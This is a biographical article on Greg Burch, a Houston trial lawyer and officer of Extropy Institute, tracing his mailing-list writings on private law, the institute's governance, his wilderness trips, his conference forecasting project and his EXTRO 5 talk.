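# Greg Burch: Texas Lawyer and Extropy Institute Officer

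## Law practice and arrival among the Extropians

Greg Burch is a Texas lawyer who was taking part in the Extropian movement by the summer of 1996 and later served as a director and then vice president of its organisation, Extropy Institute. Most of the evidence about Burch's part in the movement comes from their messages to its email discussion list. In those years Burch tried cases for a firm with Houston roots and wrote about what law might become if it depended less on the state.

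### The Extropians and their institute

The movement took its name from "extropy", which the philosopher Max More used to mean a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve. The word plays on entropy, a measure of disorder in physics, but extropy is not a measurable quantity. Extropy Institute's *Principles of Extropy* describes it as only a metaphor for whatever helps people flourish.

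Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use science and technology to go beyond present human limits, including ageing and death. Extropians are transhumanists who also share a particular set of values. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) lists seven: perpetual progress, self-transformation, practical optimism, intelligent technology, open society, self-direction and rational thinking. Open society, the value most relevant to a lawyer, meant favouring the rule of law, decentralised power, and exchange over compulsion.

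The magazine *Extropy* first appeared in 1988, and the institute grew out of it, but the institute's own documents give different dates for its founding. *Next Steps* (2006), the letter announcing that Extropy Institute would close, dates its founding by More and Tom Bell to 1990. More (1997), in *Extropy Institute: New Mission Statement and Information*, gave 1992 for the tax-exempt educational corporation. The institute may have started informally and incorporated later, though this is a guess.

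In March 1997, *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997) described the institute as a networking organisation with a magazine, a members' newsletter, conferences and several email lists. Anyone who shared its goals could join, for $30 a year in the United States. The magazine's advertised topics included how free markets and voluntary associations might take over the useful functions of government, so a lawyer with doubts about state law could find an audience there.

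More was the institute's president and the magazine's editor. According to Munk Debates' *Max More*, he was also president, from 2011 to 2020, of the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them. Natasha Vita-More, who later led the institute, writes on human enhancement. A biographical note in a 2013 book she and More edited lists her as a professor at the University of Advancing Technology. Robin Hanson, an economist, proposed "idea futures", markets in which people bet on whether a claim will prove true. The Observer's *The Tomorrow People* (1995) described Hanson as the movement's chief thinker. A much later essay, *A double feature on the extropians*, calls the group "techno-optimist transhumanist libertarians".

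### The archive and the first exchange with More

The email list began in 1991, but its surviving public archive begins in July 1996. David McFadzean posted the archive's address on 25 July, according to a subscriber's message, *History/archive of list* (1996). On 3 August, More told members in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?* (1996) that no archive existed for the first five years and that the current one was a couple of weeks old.

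The gap is in the public archive. Some members had kept their own copies, and that August Hanson suggested that one volunteer collect them and get each writer's permission to publish (quoted in More, 1996, *Re: Old Extropians Archives*). In June 1999, More reassured an alarmed member in *Re: Nextropians* that More still had practically the whole list since 1991 or 1992. Private files may therefore contain earlier messages from Burch, and the lack of any in the public archive before July 1996 is not evidence that Burch was absent from the list.

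By 4 August 1996, Burch was discussing the Extropian Principles, the movement's founding document, with their author, Max More. Members had raised the idea of adding a statement against racism. More doubted that it belonged there because the Principles set out what Extropians are for, not what they oppose. In *Re: The Extropian Principles*, Burch (1996) agreed and explained that the members had been thinking of essays for the magazine or the institute's planned website.

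Burch then turned to publicity, advising More and the movement's other "sound bite sources" to steer interviewers away from two chains of association, one running from genetic engineering through eugenics to Nazism and the other from libertarian through "gun nut" to militiaman. Burch called this "memetic mapping", a meme being an idea that spreads from person to person, and wrote of it as something "we've been talking about". That phrase and the easy tone with More suggest that Burch was not a newcomer that week, though how much earlier they had arrived is unknown. More kept to the positive approach in the 1998 Principles, where each of the seven headings names something to pursue.

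The closest thing to a personal account of how Burch came to the movement dates from three years later. *Re: MEME: First Contact with Extropian Memes* (Burch, 1999) lists ten people who influenced Burch when young, with Burch's age at the time. Arthur C. Clarke came first, for *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which Burch read when it was new. Burch listed Jacques Cousteau for using technology to enter a new environment, Robert Heinlein for showing how individuals, technology and society can fit together, and Ayn Rand for opening up "the whole world of radical individualism". Despite the subject line, Burch described the sources of these sympathies but not a first meeting with the Extropians.

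### The legal career

Burch signed the August 1996 message with a work address at the law firm Liddell Sapp and was still using an address there in December 1997. By June 1999 the address was at Locke Liddell. According to Locke Lord's firm history, Liddell Sapp Zivley Hill & LaBoon merged with Locke Purnell Rain Harrell of Dallas in 1999 to form Locke Liddell & Sapp. Burch therefore very probably stayed with the same firm through the merger.

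The Liddell Sapp side of the firm began in Houston, where two lawyers opened the original office in 1916 and Frank Liddell became a partner in 1921. The Texas Lawbook (2014), a legal news outlet, also describes Liddell Sapp as Houston-based. Houston is therefore the most likely location of Burch's office, but this is inferred from the firm's address, not from anything Burch wrote about where they worked.

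Burch described the work there in passing remarks. In *EXpedition 97*, Burch (1996) proposed a wilderness trip for the next summer and asked for a stand-in guide in case "some curmudgeon judge" scheduled a trial at short notice. The December 1996 request suggests that Burch was a litigator, and later messages support this. In *Re: Cryonics sources*, Burch (2000) mentioned years of work on wrongful death and personal injury cases, which require lawyers to put a dollar figure on a life. Burch admitted to chafing at the practice despite having done it for a living.

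The most specific case is an October 1999 trial over the coatings system on a mobile drilling rig. In *Re: LAW: Problems with Juries*, Burch (2000) reported that a federal judge heard it without a jury, and that he was pleased because the judge knew ships and seemed to enjoy the technical testimony. When another member joked that a jury of engineers would be a defence lawyer's nightmare, Burch answered that it depends on the case, and that in most of their cases he and his colleagues fought "like hell" to keep technically educated people on the jury. The evidence for this trial is Burch's own account, which names neither the parties nor the court.

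Burch's legal work also took them to China, a country they had begun studying almost three decades earlier. In December 2001 Burch (2001), in *Back from China*, described two weeks in Beijing on a case, almost exactly 23 years after their previous stay, and expected more work with Chinese lawyers. Earlier that year Burch (2001), in *Re: Chinese romance pornographic?*, had explained how Chinese forms words for new machines ("fire wagon" for the steam locomotive) and why they thought Confucian institutions were too stable to produce an industrial revolution.

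Troutman Pepper Locke has a profile of a Greg Burch who is probably the same man. He handles international litigation, arbitration and corporate transactions, mostly in energy, shipping and foreign trade, and often for Chinese clients. The firm is the successor to Burch's old one. Locke Liddell & Sapp became part of Locke Lord in 2007, and Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) announced Locke Lord's merger with Troutman Pepper in January 2025. The profile also matches Burch's Texas bar admission, his work involving ships and drilling rigs, and his Mandarin. It does not mention Extropy Institute, so the match is an inference, but a second Greg Burch is unlikely to share all of these details.

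If the match holds, the profile covers most of Burch's career. This Burch took a B.A. at the University of Washington and a law degree at the University of Texas, where they worked on the *Texas Law Review*, and spent five years in the ocean transportation business. They are admitted to the bar in Texas and Hong Kong and belong to the Maritime Law Association of the United States. They also sat on a State Bar of Texas committee on computerising the profession. The cases listed on the profile include defending a Chinese state-owned petrochemical company against a $2 billion claim in US federal court, and settlements for an American vessel operator in a $100 million dispute with a Chinese shipbuilder.

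### The October 1996 essay on law

On 9 October 1996 another member, David Musick, questioned whether state law is the only tool against violence and other social problems. Burch (1996) replied in *Re: Moving Beyond Government "Solutions"* with most of an essay on Extropian approaches to law that was already on Burch's website.

Burch starts the essay from values, ranking individual liberty and reciprocity highest. He derives them from two other Extropian commitments, self-transformation and spontaneous order (order that arises from many people's free choices without a central designer). If liberty and reciprocity come first, law is a tool people use to arrange their own lives and their dealings with one another, and using it for repression is a misuse.

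Burch then challenged the assumption that law and state power are inseparable. Burch wrote that Extropians want to free law from that assumption "as much as possible" and treat law as a way of ordering affairs by consent. As evidence that this can work, Burch pointed to "privately produced law", particularly private mediation, in which a neutral person helps the parties settle, and private arbitration, in which a neutral person decides the case. Both already existed, and Burch wanted to extend them into new areas.

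The furthest extension is polycentric law, a system in which competing private bodies, rather than one state, produce and apply legal rules. Burch wrote that "many extropians" think such codes could more or less completely replace the coercive state, a sentence that reports the view without endorsing it. Membership did not require holding this view. In the 1998 Principles, More disclaimed attachment to any particular laws or economic structures and held that Extropians could pursue their goals under many kinds of open society.

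The last step is responsibility, which Burch called the necessary corollary of liberty. In his view, people should freely accept the consequences of what they do, alone and together, and deal with others on explicit terms of reciprocity, rather than look to rights that an impersonal state grants them. He meant this to apply to "human (and posthuman)" affairs.

The essay's aims are clear, but it offers few mechanisms for achieving them. Burch's best example is mediation and arbitration, which work between parties who agreed to them, usually in a contract signed before the dispute. This example applies least to the problem that prompted the reply, because Musick's subject was violence and the victim of an assault has no contract with the attacker.

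### How private law works in a contract dispute

A hypothetical case, similar to those Burch tried, shows what arbitration can do without the state. A rig owner pays a contractor $2 million to coat a drilling rig, with a ten-year warranty. Their contract requires three arbitrators to decide any dispute and specifies which rules apply. After three years the coating peels, and the owner demands $1.5 million for repairs.

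The owner names one arbitrator, the contractor names another, and those two choose a third, perhaps a marine engineer. The parties exchange documents and bring expert witnesses to a private hearing. The arbitrators find that the contractor prepared the steel badly but that the owner skipped inspections, and they award $900,000. If the contractor pays, no judge is ever involved. Contractors often pay because other rig owners will hear about one who does not.

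The parties to an arbitration choose their own arbitrators and much of their own procedure, but the power to compel a party who refuses stays with the state. If the contractor will not arbitrate, the owner can ask a court to order it. If the contractor loses and will not pay, the owner can ask a court to confirm the award under the Federal Arbitration Act, a 1925 American statute covering maritime contracts among others. Confirmation turns the award into a court judgment, and public officers can then seize the contractor's property. The court does not retry the case, but it can throw out an award for a few serious faults, such as fraud or a biased arbitrator.

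The standard objection to polycentric law starts from that dependence. Without courts, a loser with enough money or guards can ignore the award. If each side hires its own enforcers, the enforcers may fight, and the winner will start to look like a government. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in the 1970s that competing protection agencies in one territory would tend to become something like a state, either because one came to dominate or because they agreed on a common system for resolving disputes.

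Defenders of polycentric law, including the economist David Friedman, reply that enforcement agencies would be businesses and that fighting is expensive, so two agencies whose customers might quarrel would do better to agree on an arbitrator in advance. If an agency then defied the ruling, others would be unwilling to deal with it and it would lose customers. The essay that Burch posted includes neither the objection nor the reply.

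The central question in the disagreement is whether the parties expect to need each other again. The reply is convincing for the coating contractor, who does, but much weaker for a violent stranger or for an agency so much stronger than its rivals that it doesn't need their goodwill.

Burch's later remarks show both an attraction to private law and a practicing lawyer's sense of what states do. In December 1997, Burch worried in *Re: SOC: Confucian Capitalism and the Tao of Extropy* that much of Asia might adopt Western industry without individual liberty or "the transparent rule of law". In July 2000, as members discussed a science enclave on the open ocean, Burch warned in *Re: "Free Science Clinic/Enclave"* against relying on a flag of convenience, the registration of a ship in a country with light rules. Burch saw some protection in the lack of precedent for policing such a vessel, as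 with Britain's offshore pirate radio stations, but remained "a deep skeptic" for operational and economic reasons.

A year later, while preparing for another trial, Burch returned briefly to legal theory. A member had argued that legal positivism, which defines law by the rules that actually control behaviour, need not tie law to a state. By that definition, a private code that people follow counts as law. The member also argued that positivism is compatible with natural law, which holds some rules to be valid whatever a government decrees. In *Re: Property and the Law*, Burch (2001) tentatively agreed, crediting a book by the legal scholar Richard Epstein, and thought the traditional opposition between the two theories needed rethinking. In Beijing that December, Burch saw street markets that had formed spontaneously and outlasted official attempts to suppress them, and reported a "great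 hunger" for legality and mutuality in place of command.

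## Director and vice president of Extropy Institute

Burch helped plan the institute's future before holding any office there. Newsletter items from December 1996 describe a meeting in a London pub on 3 November, at which Burch, Sarah Marr, Martin Traynor and Nicholas Bostrom (the philosopher now known as Nick Bostrom) discussed the state of transhumanism and possible new initiatives for the institute. Marr's ideas about scientific and professional networking became central to the institute's subsequent direction. About five months after the meeting, Burch began signing messages as a director.

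### Dating the two offices

No announcement of either appointment has come to light, so the dates depend on Burch's email signatures. The signature in *EXpedition 97 is Three Months Away!* (Burch, 1997), sent on 4 April 1997, gave a name, some addresses and an advertisement for a backpacking trip, but no title. On 26 April, in a message about environmentalism, Burch signed as "Attorney", "Director, Extropy Institute" and "Wilderness Guide".

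Burch therefore probably became a director between 4 and 26 April 1997. The appointment could be somewhat earlier, since people can be slow to update a signature, but it is unlikely to be later. In July 1998 Burch mentioned having worked in the organisation for over a year, which fits an appointment in April 1997.

Burch (1999) still signed *META* as a director on 28 February 1999 ("META" was the tag for messages about the list itself). The earliest known signature as vice president dates from 19 June 1999, so the promotion probably came between those dates. Burch was still using the title on 21 October 2000, in a note about the novelist Greg Egan. When Burch stopped being vice president is unknown. The institute listed them as a director a few years later, so they either stayed on the board throughout or returned to it.

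### How the institute ran in 1998

In July 1998 Harvey Newstrom, a member, complained of knowing almost nothing about the institute and asked about its meetings, elections, bylaws, projects, finance reports, nonprofit filings, board and committees, and how a member could become more involved. Full membership cost $95 a year by then, according to prices More had published the previous November.

Burch replied on 18 July, describing a very small operation. The institute was a nonprofit corporation in good standing, with directors and officers. Its board met, usually by telephone, and it kept the records and filings that its nonprofit status required. Nobody was drawing a salary. The institute had paid officers at times, but never enough, in Burch's view, to compensate them fairly. In recent years More had done almost all the work, unpaid, with a good deal of help from Vita-More.

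That dependence on one person had already kept the institute from holding a planned conference. More had announced a fourth EXTRO conference for August 1998, but Burch now told members that it would not happen that year because More had not had the time. Burch hoped to hold it in 1999 and thought that much more likely if a company or a wealthy individual sponsored it.

The magazine was doing better. Moving to the web had cut its costs, and it had a new main editor. More stepped down that April after eight years of editing and handed the job to Alexander "Sasha" Chislenko (More, 1998, *New Main Editor for Extropy Online*). More remained editor-in-chief and oversaw the magazine's general direction. In his reply, Burch called Chislenko the "chief editor" and reported that new material was on the way. The newsletter was to go online too.

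The institute had spent a year trying to build a richer discussion system than a plain email list. Burch gave the project's status as "any day now" and blamed intermittent volunteer labour. More (1998) had meanwhile planned a simpler change, telling subscribers in *META* in May that the list would split within days into one open to everybody and one reserved for members who wanted to go beyond debating the basics. David McFadzean, the institute's electronic communications officer, was to handle questions. In June 1999, more ambitious software was still only a plan.

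Burch ended the reply by asking for workers, saying that the institute welcomed good ideas but needed people who would do "real work on a regular schedule".

In his reply, Burch was frank about labour but said much less about control. He did not mention elections, bylaws or committees, or explain who chose the directors or how to remove one. He assured Newstrom that financial records existed but gave no figures and did not explain how a member might see the accounts.

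### The institute's explainer

Burch, rather than the president, answered Newstrom, and took on similar work elsewhere. In August 1998 Burch drafted answers for a list of frequently asked questions that Bostrom was compiling. Burch's answer on how to get involved in transhumanism named Extropy Institute first, as the oldest organisation, followed by the World Transhumanist Association, the nanotechnology groups and the cryonics organisation Alcor. The draft gives the institute's founding date as 1988, which differs from both dates in the institute's own documents.

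Burch often spoke for the institute and put the title under messages of every kind, including personal ones, so readers could not always tell which were official. Around the start of 2000, Burch announced a website that would track groups hostile to transhumanist goals. A newcomer to the list found this alarming and assumed that the institute's leadership supported the project because Burch was vice president. Burch replied on 3 January that the "watch list" was a personal project, and asked whether Bill Clinton's saxophone playing counted as government policy.

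It is unknown how much legal or financial work the offices involved. Burch was a trial lawyer on a six-person board, but none of these messages describes him giving the institute legal advice, preparing its filings or handling its money. As a director, he had at least the duty American law gives every nonprofit director to oversee the organization with reasonable care and loyalty. A vice president's duties normally depend on the bylaws, one of the subjects the reply to Newstrom left out. Tax returns might show when Burch held each office, since charities of this kind list their directors and officers on them, although the smallest charities did not have to file in those years.

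### Governing the list

Burch's legal training is easiest to see in the rules for the email list. He posted them on 22 August 1998 in *META* (Burch, 1998) as rules the institute had adopted, with a covering note on behalf of its officers and directors. He did not claim to have written them, but phrases such as "is deemed to be" suggest that a lawyer helped write them.

The list had started out with a detailed charter, and for a long time only members and other paying subscribers could use it. Most of them knew one another. Around 1995 it moved to standard software and dropped the fee, and strangers arrived. The new rules treated subscription as agreement to their terms, banned insults and "flame wars", and set out a procedure for complaints:

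1. Any subscriber, or any two directors, could complain about a message. The complaint had to identify the message and certify that the complainant had already tried in good faith to settle the matter privately.
2. The institute would try to resolve the dispute off the list.
3. If that failed, it would either expel the offender or tell the complainant that it would take no action.
4. Whoever lost could appeal to a panel of members who were neither directors nor officers, and the panel's decision was final.

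This looks like a small version of the private law Burch had recommended in October 1996, with consent first, then mediation, then a ruling by a neutral panel. The last step resembles his proposal least, because the institute alone picked the panel and could report that it had been unable to form one. The institute also kept the right to expel anyone without notice and promised the procedure only as a courtesy. These one-sided terms were probably tolerable because subscribers could easily leave the email list.

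Burch explained the retreat from the old charter in the February 1999 message, when members were again proposing custom software, this time to let readers filter messages collectively. The first list had run on purpose-built software and a charter meant to put Extropian ideas of self-government into practice. He thought neither had lived up to its promise, because the community could not pay for steady upkeep. A breakdown that took even a couple of days to fix could scatter the subscribers. Private dispute resolution had the same weakness, because "good justice is swift justice" and disputants and arbiters had to give their time promptly.

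Burch did not think this proved that private constitutions were a bad idea, and he was willing to try a better filtering system if someone could guarantee that it would be maintained. The result was still awkward for a movement interested in replacing state law, because a few hundred emails a week had strained a volunteer legal system whose heaviest penalty was expulsion from a mailing list.

### The list as an incubator

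In June 1999 a subscriber posting as Heywood Floyd, the name of a character in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, complained that the list's well-known early members had gone quiet and were presumably writing to one another in private. More answered that there were many reasons for silence. He was working about 80 hours a week, he said, and some of the others had probably got what they wanted from the list. Two days later, in *META*, More (1999) raised the possibility of shutting down a list, evidently this one, while the institute reconsidered its function.

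Burch joined the discussion on 19 June with a message presented as a restatement of More's points, but it amounts to a case for keeping the list going. Burch began by saying that many of the missing members were still close to the institute but had become too busy, because the projects they used to discuss had turned into more than full-time jobs. One person, as closely associated with transhumanism as More, no longer opened their own email. Burch considered this good news because it meant that the original vision had been "essentially valid" and that clever people were now doing more than talking.

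Burch preferred to call the list an incubator rather than a seed pod that had done its job. Mainstream writers such as Francis Fukuyama and George Will were taking the idea of a posthuman future seriously, more people were coming across it every day, and the list was one of the main places where they formed an opinion of the movement. New ideas also started there and reached people who no longer subscribed. Bad behaviour on the list could therefore do harm. If a young biologist or engineer left in disgust at the squabbling, one fewer person would be working on the future, and Burch thought such losses could "literally postpone key developments".

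The rest of the message lists things to do. Readers could help run that August's conference, join the institute, give a little money, or form a local group as the Textropians had. They could write for the magazine or a local newspaper, send a story idea to a television reporter, or offer a guest lecture. Burch also recommended the Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology, and the libertarian organisations Cato and Reason. Above all, Burch wanted people to meet, and wrote that a lot of real work had got done in the hotel bar on the Saturday night of the last Foresight conference.

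The argument is weakest where it treats absence as a sign of success. People also leave a mailing list because they are bored, annoyed or no longer convinced, and an outsider can't tell them from those who left to build something. Burch named nobody who had left for a project. More's own reply had allowed that some members might simply have had enough of the list, and another participant pointed out that argumentative and badly informed subscribers had plagued it since the early 1990s. Such squabbling could have driven away veterans as well as promising newcomers.

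A message Burch wrote in February makes the claim look even weaker. Burch said that subscriptions were much higher than before but that turnover had also risen, and few of those short-stay subscribers can have left to become full-time pioneers. Burch also cited the many original subscribers "still here" as evidence that the community worked, but four months later treated the absence of original subscribers as encouraging. Both observations may be accurate, since some stayed and others left, but an argument that treats either as good news needs numbers to support it. Someone with the early archives could have identified the most frequent posters of 1992 and found out what each was doing in 1999. Burch's case for looking after the list doesn't depend on the claim, because newcomers would judge the movement by what they read there, whatever the early subscribers had gone on to do.

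### The last known board and the closure

The latest evidence of Burch in office is Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ*, which survives in a mirror copy. It names six directors: Natasha Vita-More, Greg Burch, Max More, Robert Bradbury, Mark Miller and David McFadzean. The directors governed the institute and made its management decisions. They were elected, but the FAQ does not identify the voters. Burch is listed directly after Vita-More, who was president by 2006. That order would fit a vice president, but the FAQ gives no titles.

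The undated FAQ cites works from 2003 and lists the gerontologist Roy Walford, who died in April 2004, among the institute's current advisers. Unless the institute was slow to update the page, the text dates from 2003 or early 2004. Burch's first and last known appearances as a director would then be at least six years apart.

On 3 May 2006, Vita-More (2006) told members in *ANNOUNCE* that the board had voted unanimously to close the institute, whose mission it considered "essentially completed". The website would become a reference library. Vita-More wanted the effort to go next into the proactionary principle, More's answer to the precautionary principle. More's November 2005 draft, in *The Proactionary Principle*, said that decision makers should treat technological risks on the same basis as natural ones and revisit their decisions later, when conditions might have changed.

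Reason's *Extropy Institute Closes* praised the institute's "ground-breaking intellectual work" and wished the new campaign luck. Fight Aging!'s *Chapter's End* agreed that the institute had achieved its original goals but thought it had effectively ended a few years earlier, once it was clear that it would not try to expand as Foresight had. Like Burch in 1999, the board treated a decline in activity as a sign that the work had succeeded. Its explanation is open to the same doubt, since an organisation that had run for years on one person's unpaid time could also have closed because that person, or everyone else, was tired.

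Whether Burch voted on the closure is unknown. The announcement names no directors, and the only officers identifiable from that last year are Vita-More, the president, and More, who was signing as chairman in November 2005. Burch was more likely than not still on the board, since it was small and no resignation has surfaced, and in that case the unanimous vote included their vote.

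## Conferences, the Texas group and the wilderness trips

The sociologist James Hughes wrote in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (2002) that most people who considered themselves Extropians had never met another one. They knew the movement as an email list. Burch worked hard to bring them together in person, first on a mountain trail and later at the institute's conferences.

### EXpedition 97

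In December 1996, some months before he became a director, Burch proposed a backpacking trip for 3–7 July 1997 in the Pecos Wilderness, near Santa Fe, New Mexico. Members had discussed the need for "more frequent and varied opportunities" to meet, and the institute had held only two conferences by then.

The organizers chose the Pecos for practical reasons. Albuquerque airport was about equally inconvenient for everybody, people from either coast might not know the area, and Burch knew it well. They would have preferred somewhere emptier, but a trip there would have taken a full week. The route was easy, at most six to eight miles on days with full packs, with lighter day hikes from base camps and perhaps a summit. Burch offered to coach novices on training and equipment, and suggested that anyone already planning to get fitter could use the trip as a goal.

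In *EXpedition97 is two months away!*, Burch (1997) listed himself, More, Vita-More and Nadia Raven St. Crow as definite for the trip, Steve Petri as probable, and Gregory Houston, Peter McCluskey and Dejan Vucinic as maybes. Several others had shown interest.

*EXpedition97 and Beyond* (Burch, 1997), dated 9 July, lists the five people who went: More, McCluskey, Petri, Leslie Aimone and Burch. The wording suggests that the list is complete, so Vita-More very probably did not go, despite having been listed earlier as definite.

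The hikers camped while the Sojourner rover was starting to explore Mars. Their ideas for future trips included backpacking in Valles Marineris, a Martian canyon system, and scuba diving on Jupiter's moon Europa. Burch suggested that the next year's trip be rafting, perhaps in the Grand Canyon, or diving at Cozumel. Whether a second trip took place is unknown, though Burch was still signing messages as "Wilderness Guide" in June 2001.

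### No trace at EXTRO 3

EXTRO 3 opened in San Jose on 9 August 1997, a month after the hike, but there is no evidence that Burch spoke or attended. Neither the programme in Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits* nor the announcement that More (1997) posted in April lists a talk or panel by Burch. Mark Miller, later a fellow director, gave the talk closest to Burch's interests, "Computer Security as the Future of Law".

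Three people who attended EXTRO 3 posted accounts, and none mentions Burch. *my EXTRO 3 perspective* (Bishop, 1997) names more than twenty people, but Bishop had kept no notes and asked readers to help with forgotten names. *EXTRO-3* (Reynolds, 1997) covers only the first day, and *Extro and environs* (Aegis, 1997) is mostly about travelling around California afterwards. As a new director, Burch would normally have wanted to go, and Max More had promised a couple of hundred people, so Burch could easily have attended without any of the three mentioning him.

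Burch is also missing from the programmes for 1994 and 1995. Tom Bell spoke on polycentric law at the 1994 conference, two years before Burch's essay on the subject.

### The Textropians and the Timeline to 2020

Burch's first documented conference work was for EXTRO 4, held at Berkeley on 7–8 August 1999. More had been too busy to organise a conference in 1998. The theme was biotechnology, and Extropy Institute's invitation, *Extro 4*, promised researchers such as Cynthia Kenyon, who had extended the lives of laboratory worms, and sessions on explaining unusual ideas to the public. Burch's contribution was a group forecast of science, technology and society over the next twenty years.

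They ran it with Billy and Jocelyn Brown and other Textropians. This Texas group had its own web address, which hosted the forecast, but its size, its founding date and how often it met are unknown. Hughes described the movement in 2002 and mentioned local groups in California, Washington and Boston, but none in Texas, so the Textropians may have been small, or inactive by then.

On 27 June, Burch (1999) laid out the plan in *EXTRO4*. The Textropians would put up a website and collect comments for about two weeks, then close it and collate the results into one or more timelines. Conference-goers could read and annotate the timelines in the public areas. After dinner on the Saturday, the Textropians would present the project and lead a discussion. They would later combine everything into a hypertext document on the institute's website.

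The site opened on 6 July with eight broad areas, each leading to pages on particular developments. In a second *EXTRO4* message, Burch (1999) asked when each development would become possible, available, common and ubiquitous. Asking for four dates was sensible, because a technology can work in a laboratory decades before most people own it, and forecasters who seem to disagree about a date may be thinking of different stages.

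Burch admitted that the method for collecting the dates was "a little kludgey". The group had designed a database but had no time to build it, so they used CritLink, the Foresight Institute's tool for attaching comments to web pages. Someone who thought autonomous software agents would be common by 2020 had to find the relevant page, copy the cell "2020 - C" into one field, and then copy the whole row for 2020 into another so that the program could place the comment.

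The programmer Hal Finney liked the project but told Burch the next day that most of the topics had no definitions. "Expectation of Immortality", for example, could mean the date when the forecaster expected immortality or the date when the public would come to expect it. There were also more than a hundred topics, which would leave few commenters for each. Each topic called for four dates, so forecasters would have to estimate over 400 dates in two weeks.

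Finney also wanted options for "before 2000" and "after 2020", which could have changed the results. Suppose ten people consider when human-equivalent AI, one of the listed topics, will become possible. Six choose 2008, 2010, 2012, 2014, 2016 and 2018, and the other four expect it after 2020. If the table has no place for those four answers, the median of the recorded dates is 2013, while the median for all ten people is 2017. Sceptics could still write a general comment on the page, but whoever collated the dates would have had to remember to count it. The early end of the scale had a similar problem, because one topic was a computer speed of one gigaflops (a billion calculations a second), which supercomputers had passed in the 1980s.

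Burch replied from work the next morning that the group had run out of time for definitions after some technical trouble, and that they invited people to propose their own as comments. The list was deliberately long because Burch hoped it would lead people to the subjects where they had expertise, "particularly strong opinions" or, ideally, both. This is a reasonable way to find experts, but it also attracts enthusiasts for a technology, who may well expect it too soon.

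Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was writing about how to get from existing software to an AI more intelligent than people, raised a different kind of doubt. He called the project interesting but told Burch that a futurist sees possibilities where a "Singularitarian" sees goals. (The Singularity is the point at which such an AI would make the future impossible to predict.) Yudkowsky was working toward that AI, while the Textropians were asking what would probably happen.

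In a third *EXTRO4* message on 10 July, Burch (1999) appealed again for "even a few comments", which suggests that few had arrived. The conference programme includes "Timeline for Technological Developments" by Burch and the Textropians, so the Saturday session very likely went ahead. No collated timeline or final synthesis has come to light, and the group may never have finished one. Without it there are no forecasts to check, since the line about software agents being common by 2020 was only Burch's example of how to enter a comment. Every date in the table has now passed, so a surviving copy would be easy to score.

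### Sizing up the opposition

By early 2001 Burch's attention had moved from forecasting new technologies to the people who opposed them. That February Burch sent the list a link to an International Forum on Globalization conference, with the advice to "be VERY afraid". Samantha Atkins, another member, asked why, and thought it would be better to hold events with a different viewpoint. Vita-More also thought talking was better than being afraid. She expected Jeremy Rifkin, a prominent American critic of biotechnology, to draw attention to the conference, and wanted to answer its topics one by one at the next EXTRO.

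Burch explained that the warning was a joke borrowed from a horror film's advertising, and agreed about organising a counterweight. Burch also wanted to understand why the other side was so good at getting its message out, and put this habit of mind down to working as an "adversarial advocate".

Burch's explanation began with journalists and politicians. Journalists, he argued, mostly came from the humanities, where professors had been ignorant and suspicious of science since the 1960s. Politicians tended to have a similar education and could build a career without knowing how technology or business worked. The public also knew little science, so it could not easily correct either group.

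Burch then asked how anything rational gets done, and gave two answers. Scientists work mostly in laboratories and journals, where the wider culture doesn't affect them unless they need public money or a legislature intervenes, and companies make things that people want to buy. But companies mostly advertise what is on sale today, and Burch put this "cultural horizon of capital" at two years at most on average. Few businesses therefore pay anyone to make the general case for progress. Burch thought scientists were mostly terrible at making it, and that people like Carl Sagan were too rare.

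Burch's strongest point is about advertising. If everyone benefits from public support for research, no single company has much reason to pay for advertising to build it, and the few exceptions he noted were large industrial firms with long-term investments. His claims about journalists and professors are much weaker. He cited no survey of what either group believed, and did not consider that the critics might be persuasive because some of their worries were justified. That June, Vita-More wrote that polls showed more support for stem cell research than expected, which is hard to reconcile with a public debate as heavily biased against research as Burch believed.

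### The talk at EXTRO 5

The institute built EXTRO 5, held in San Jose on 15–17 June 2001, around this opposition. In *EXTRO-5*, More (2001) promised a response to influential critics such as Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who wanted humanity to give up some technologies as too dangerous. About 150 people attended, according to Reason's *Live from Extro-5*.

Burch gave the Saturday banquet address and, billed as "Luddite Tracker", sat on the closing panel about resistance from "bioconservatives and technophobes". On 20 June Burch thanked those who had praised the talk and wrote of the pleasure of meeting correspondents in person for the first time.

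Burch put the talk online on 25 June. In a message that Burch quoted that day, the novelist and critic Damien Broderick called it excellent but "far too structured by the rhetoric of conflict and even battle". Broderick accepted that there might one day be a literal battle, and that in some cases there already was one, but thought the language self-defeating. He agreed with Finney, who had written that Extropians should look for ways to address people's genuine difficulties with future technology and stop trying to vanquish opponents. Burch hoped to reply within the week.

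*Techies vs. Neo-Luddites* (Angelica, 2001), a report on the conference, quotes Burch at length on why conflict was unavoidable. It describes Burch as a Houston attorney and the institute's vice president, which supports the inference about where Burch practised and shows that Burch was still vice president in June 2001. The report does not identify the session at which Burch made the remarks. They read like a prepared text and fit Broderick's description, so they may come from the banquet talk, but Burch could also have made them on the panel.

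Burch began with religion, saying that Extropians could not accept limits on knowledge or action imposed "in the name of supernaturalism". In politics, he said, they did not want to force their plans on anyone, but individual autonomy was "fundamentally incompatible" with the restrictions that both cultural conservatives and progressives wanted. He singled out the bioethicist Leon Kass, whose case against human cloning and genetic augmentation Extropians dismissed as irrational "moral disgust".

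This is convincing about Kass, since no safety test would satisfy someone who thinks cloning is wrong in itself, but less so about people who worry about contaminated food or corporate control. Vita-More told Angelica that many such concerns were "valid to a degree" and that both sides could agree on extending and improving life. Grigg (2001) reports in *regarding great Extro-5 speakers and quotes* that the novelist Greg Bear, on the panel, kept urging speakers to come across as nice people as well as win the argument.

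Burch's side of the disagreement has some merit. Congress was then considering a bill to ban human cloning, and Ronald Bailey, a Reason writer on the same panel, warned that it would block stem cell research too. Such a ban would stop the research however courteous the debate had been. But the decision belonged to legislators and the public, most of whom were neither Extropians nor followers of Rifkin. A trial lawyer has to persuade only the jury, not opposing counsel, and jurors notice how a lawyer behaves. By that comparison, Burch was right that some opponents would never change their minds, and Bear was right about how to speak in front of everyone else.

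### The Progress Action Coalition

Vita-More used the closing panel to launch the Progress Action Coalition, or Pro-Act, which was to bring together groups in favour of technological progress. Burch helped create it. In her 27 June announcement to the list, Vita-More wrote that she, More, Burch, Harvey Newstrom and E. Shaun Russell had "put our ideas together", and she signed as director "with" the other four. The announcement gives no title for Burch, whose share of the work is unknown.

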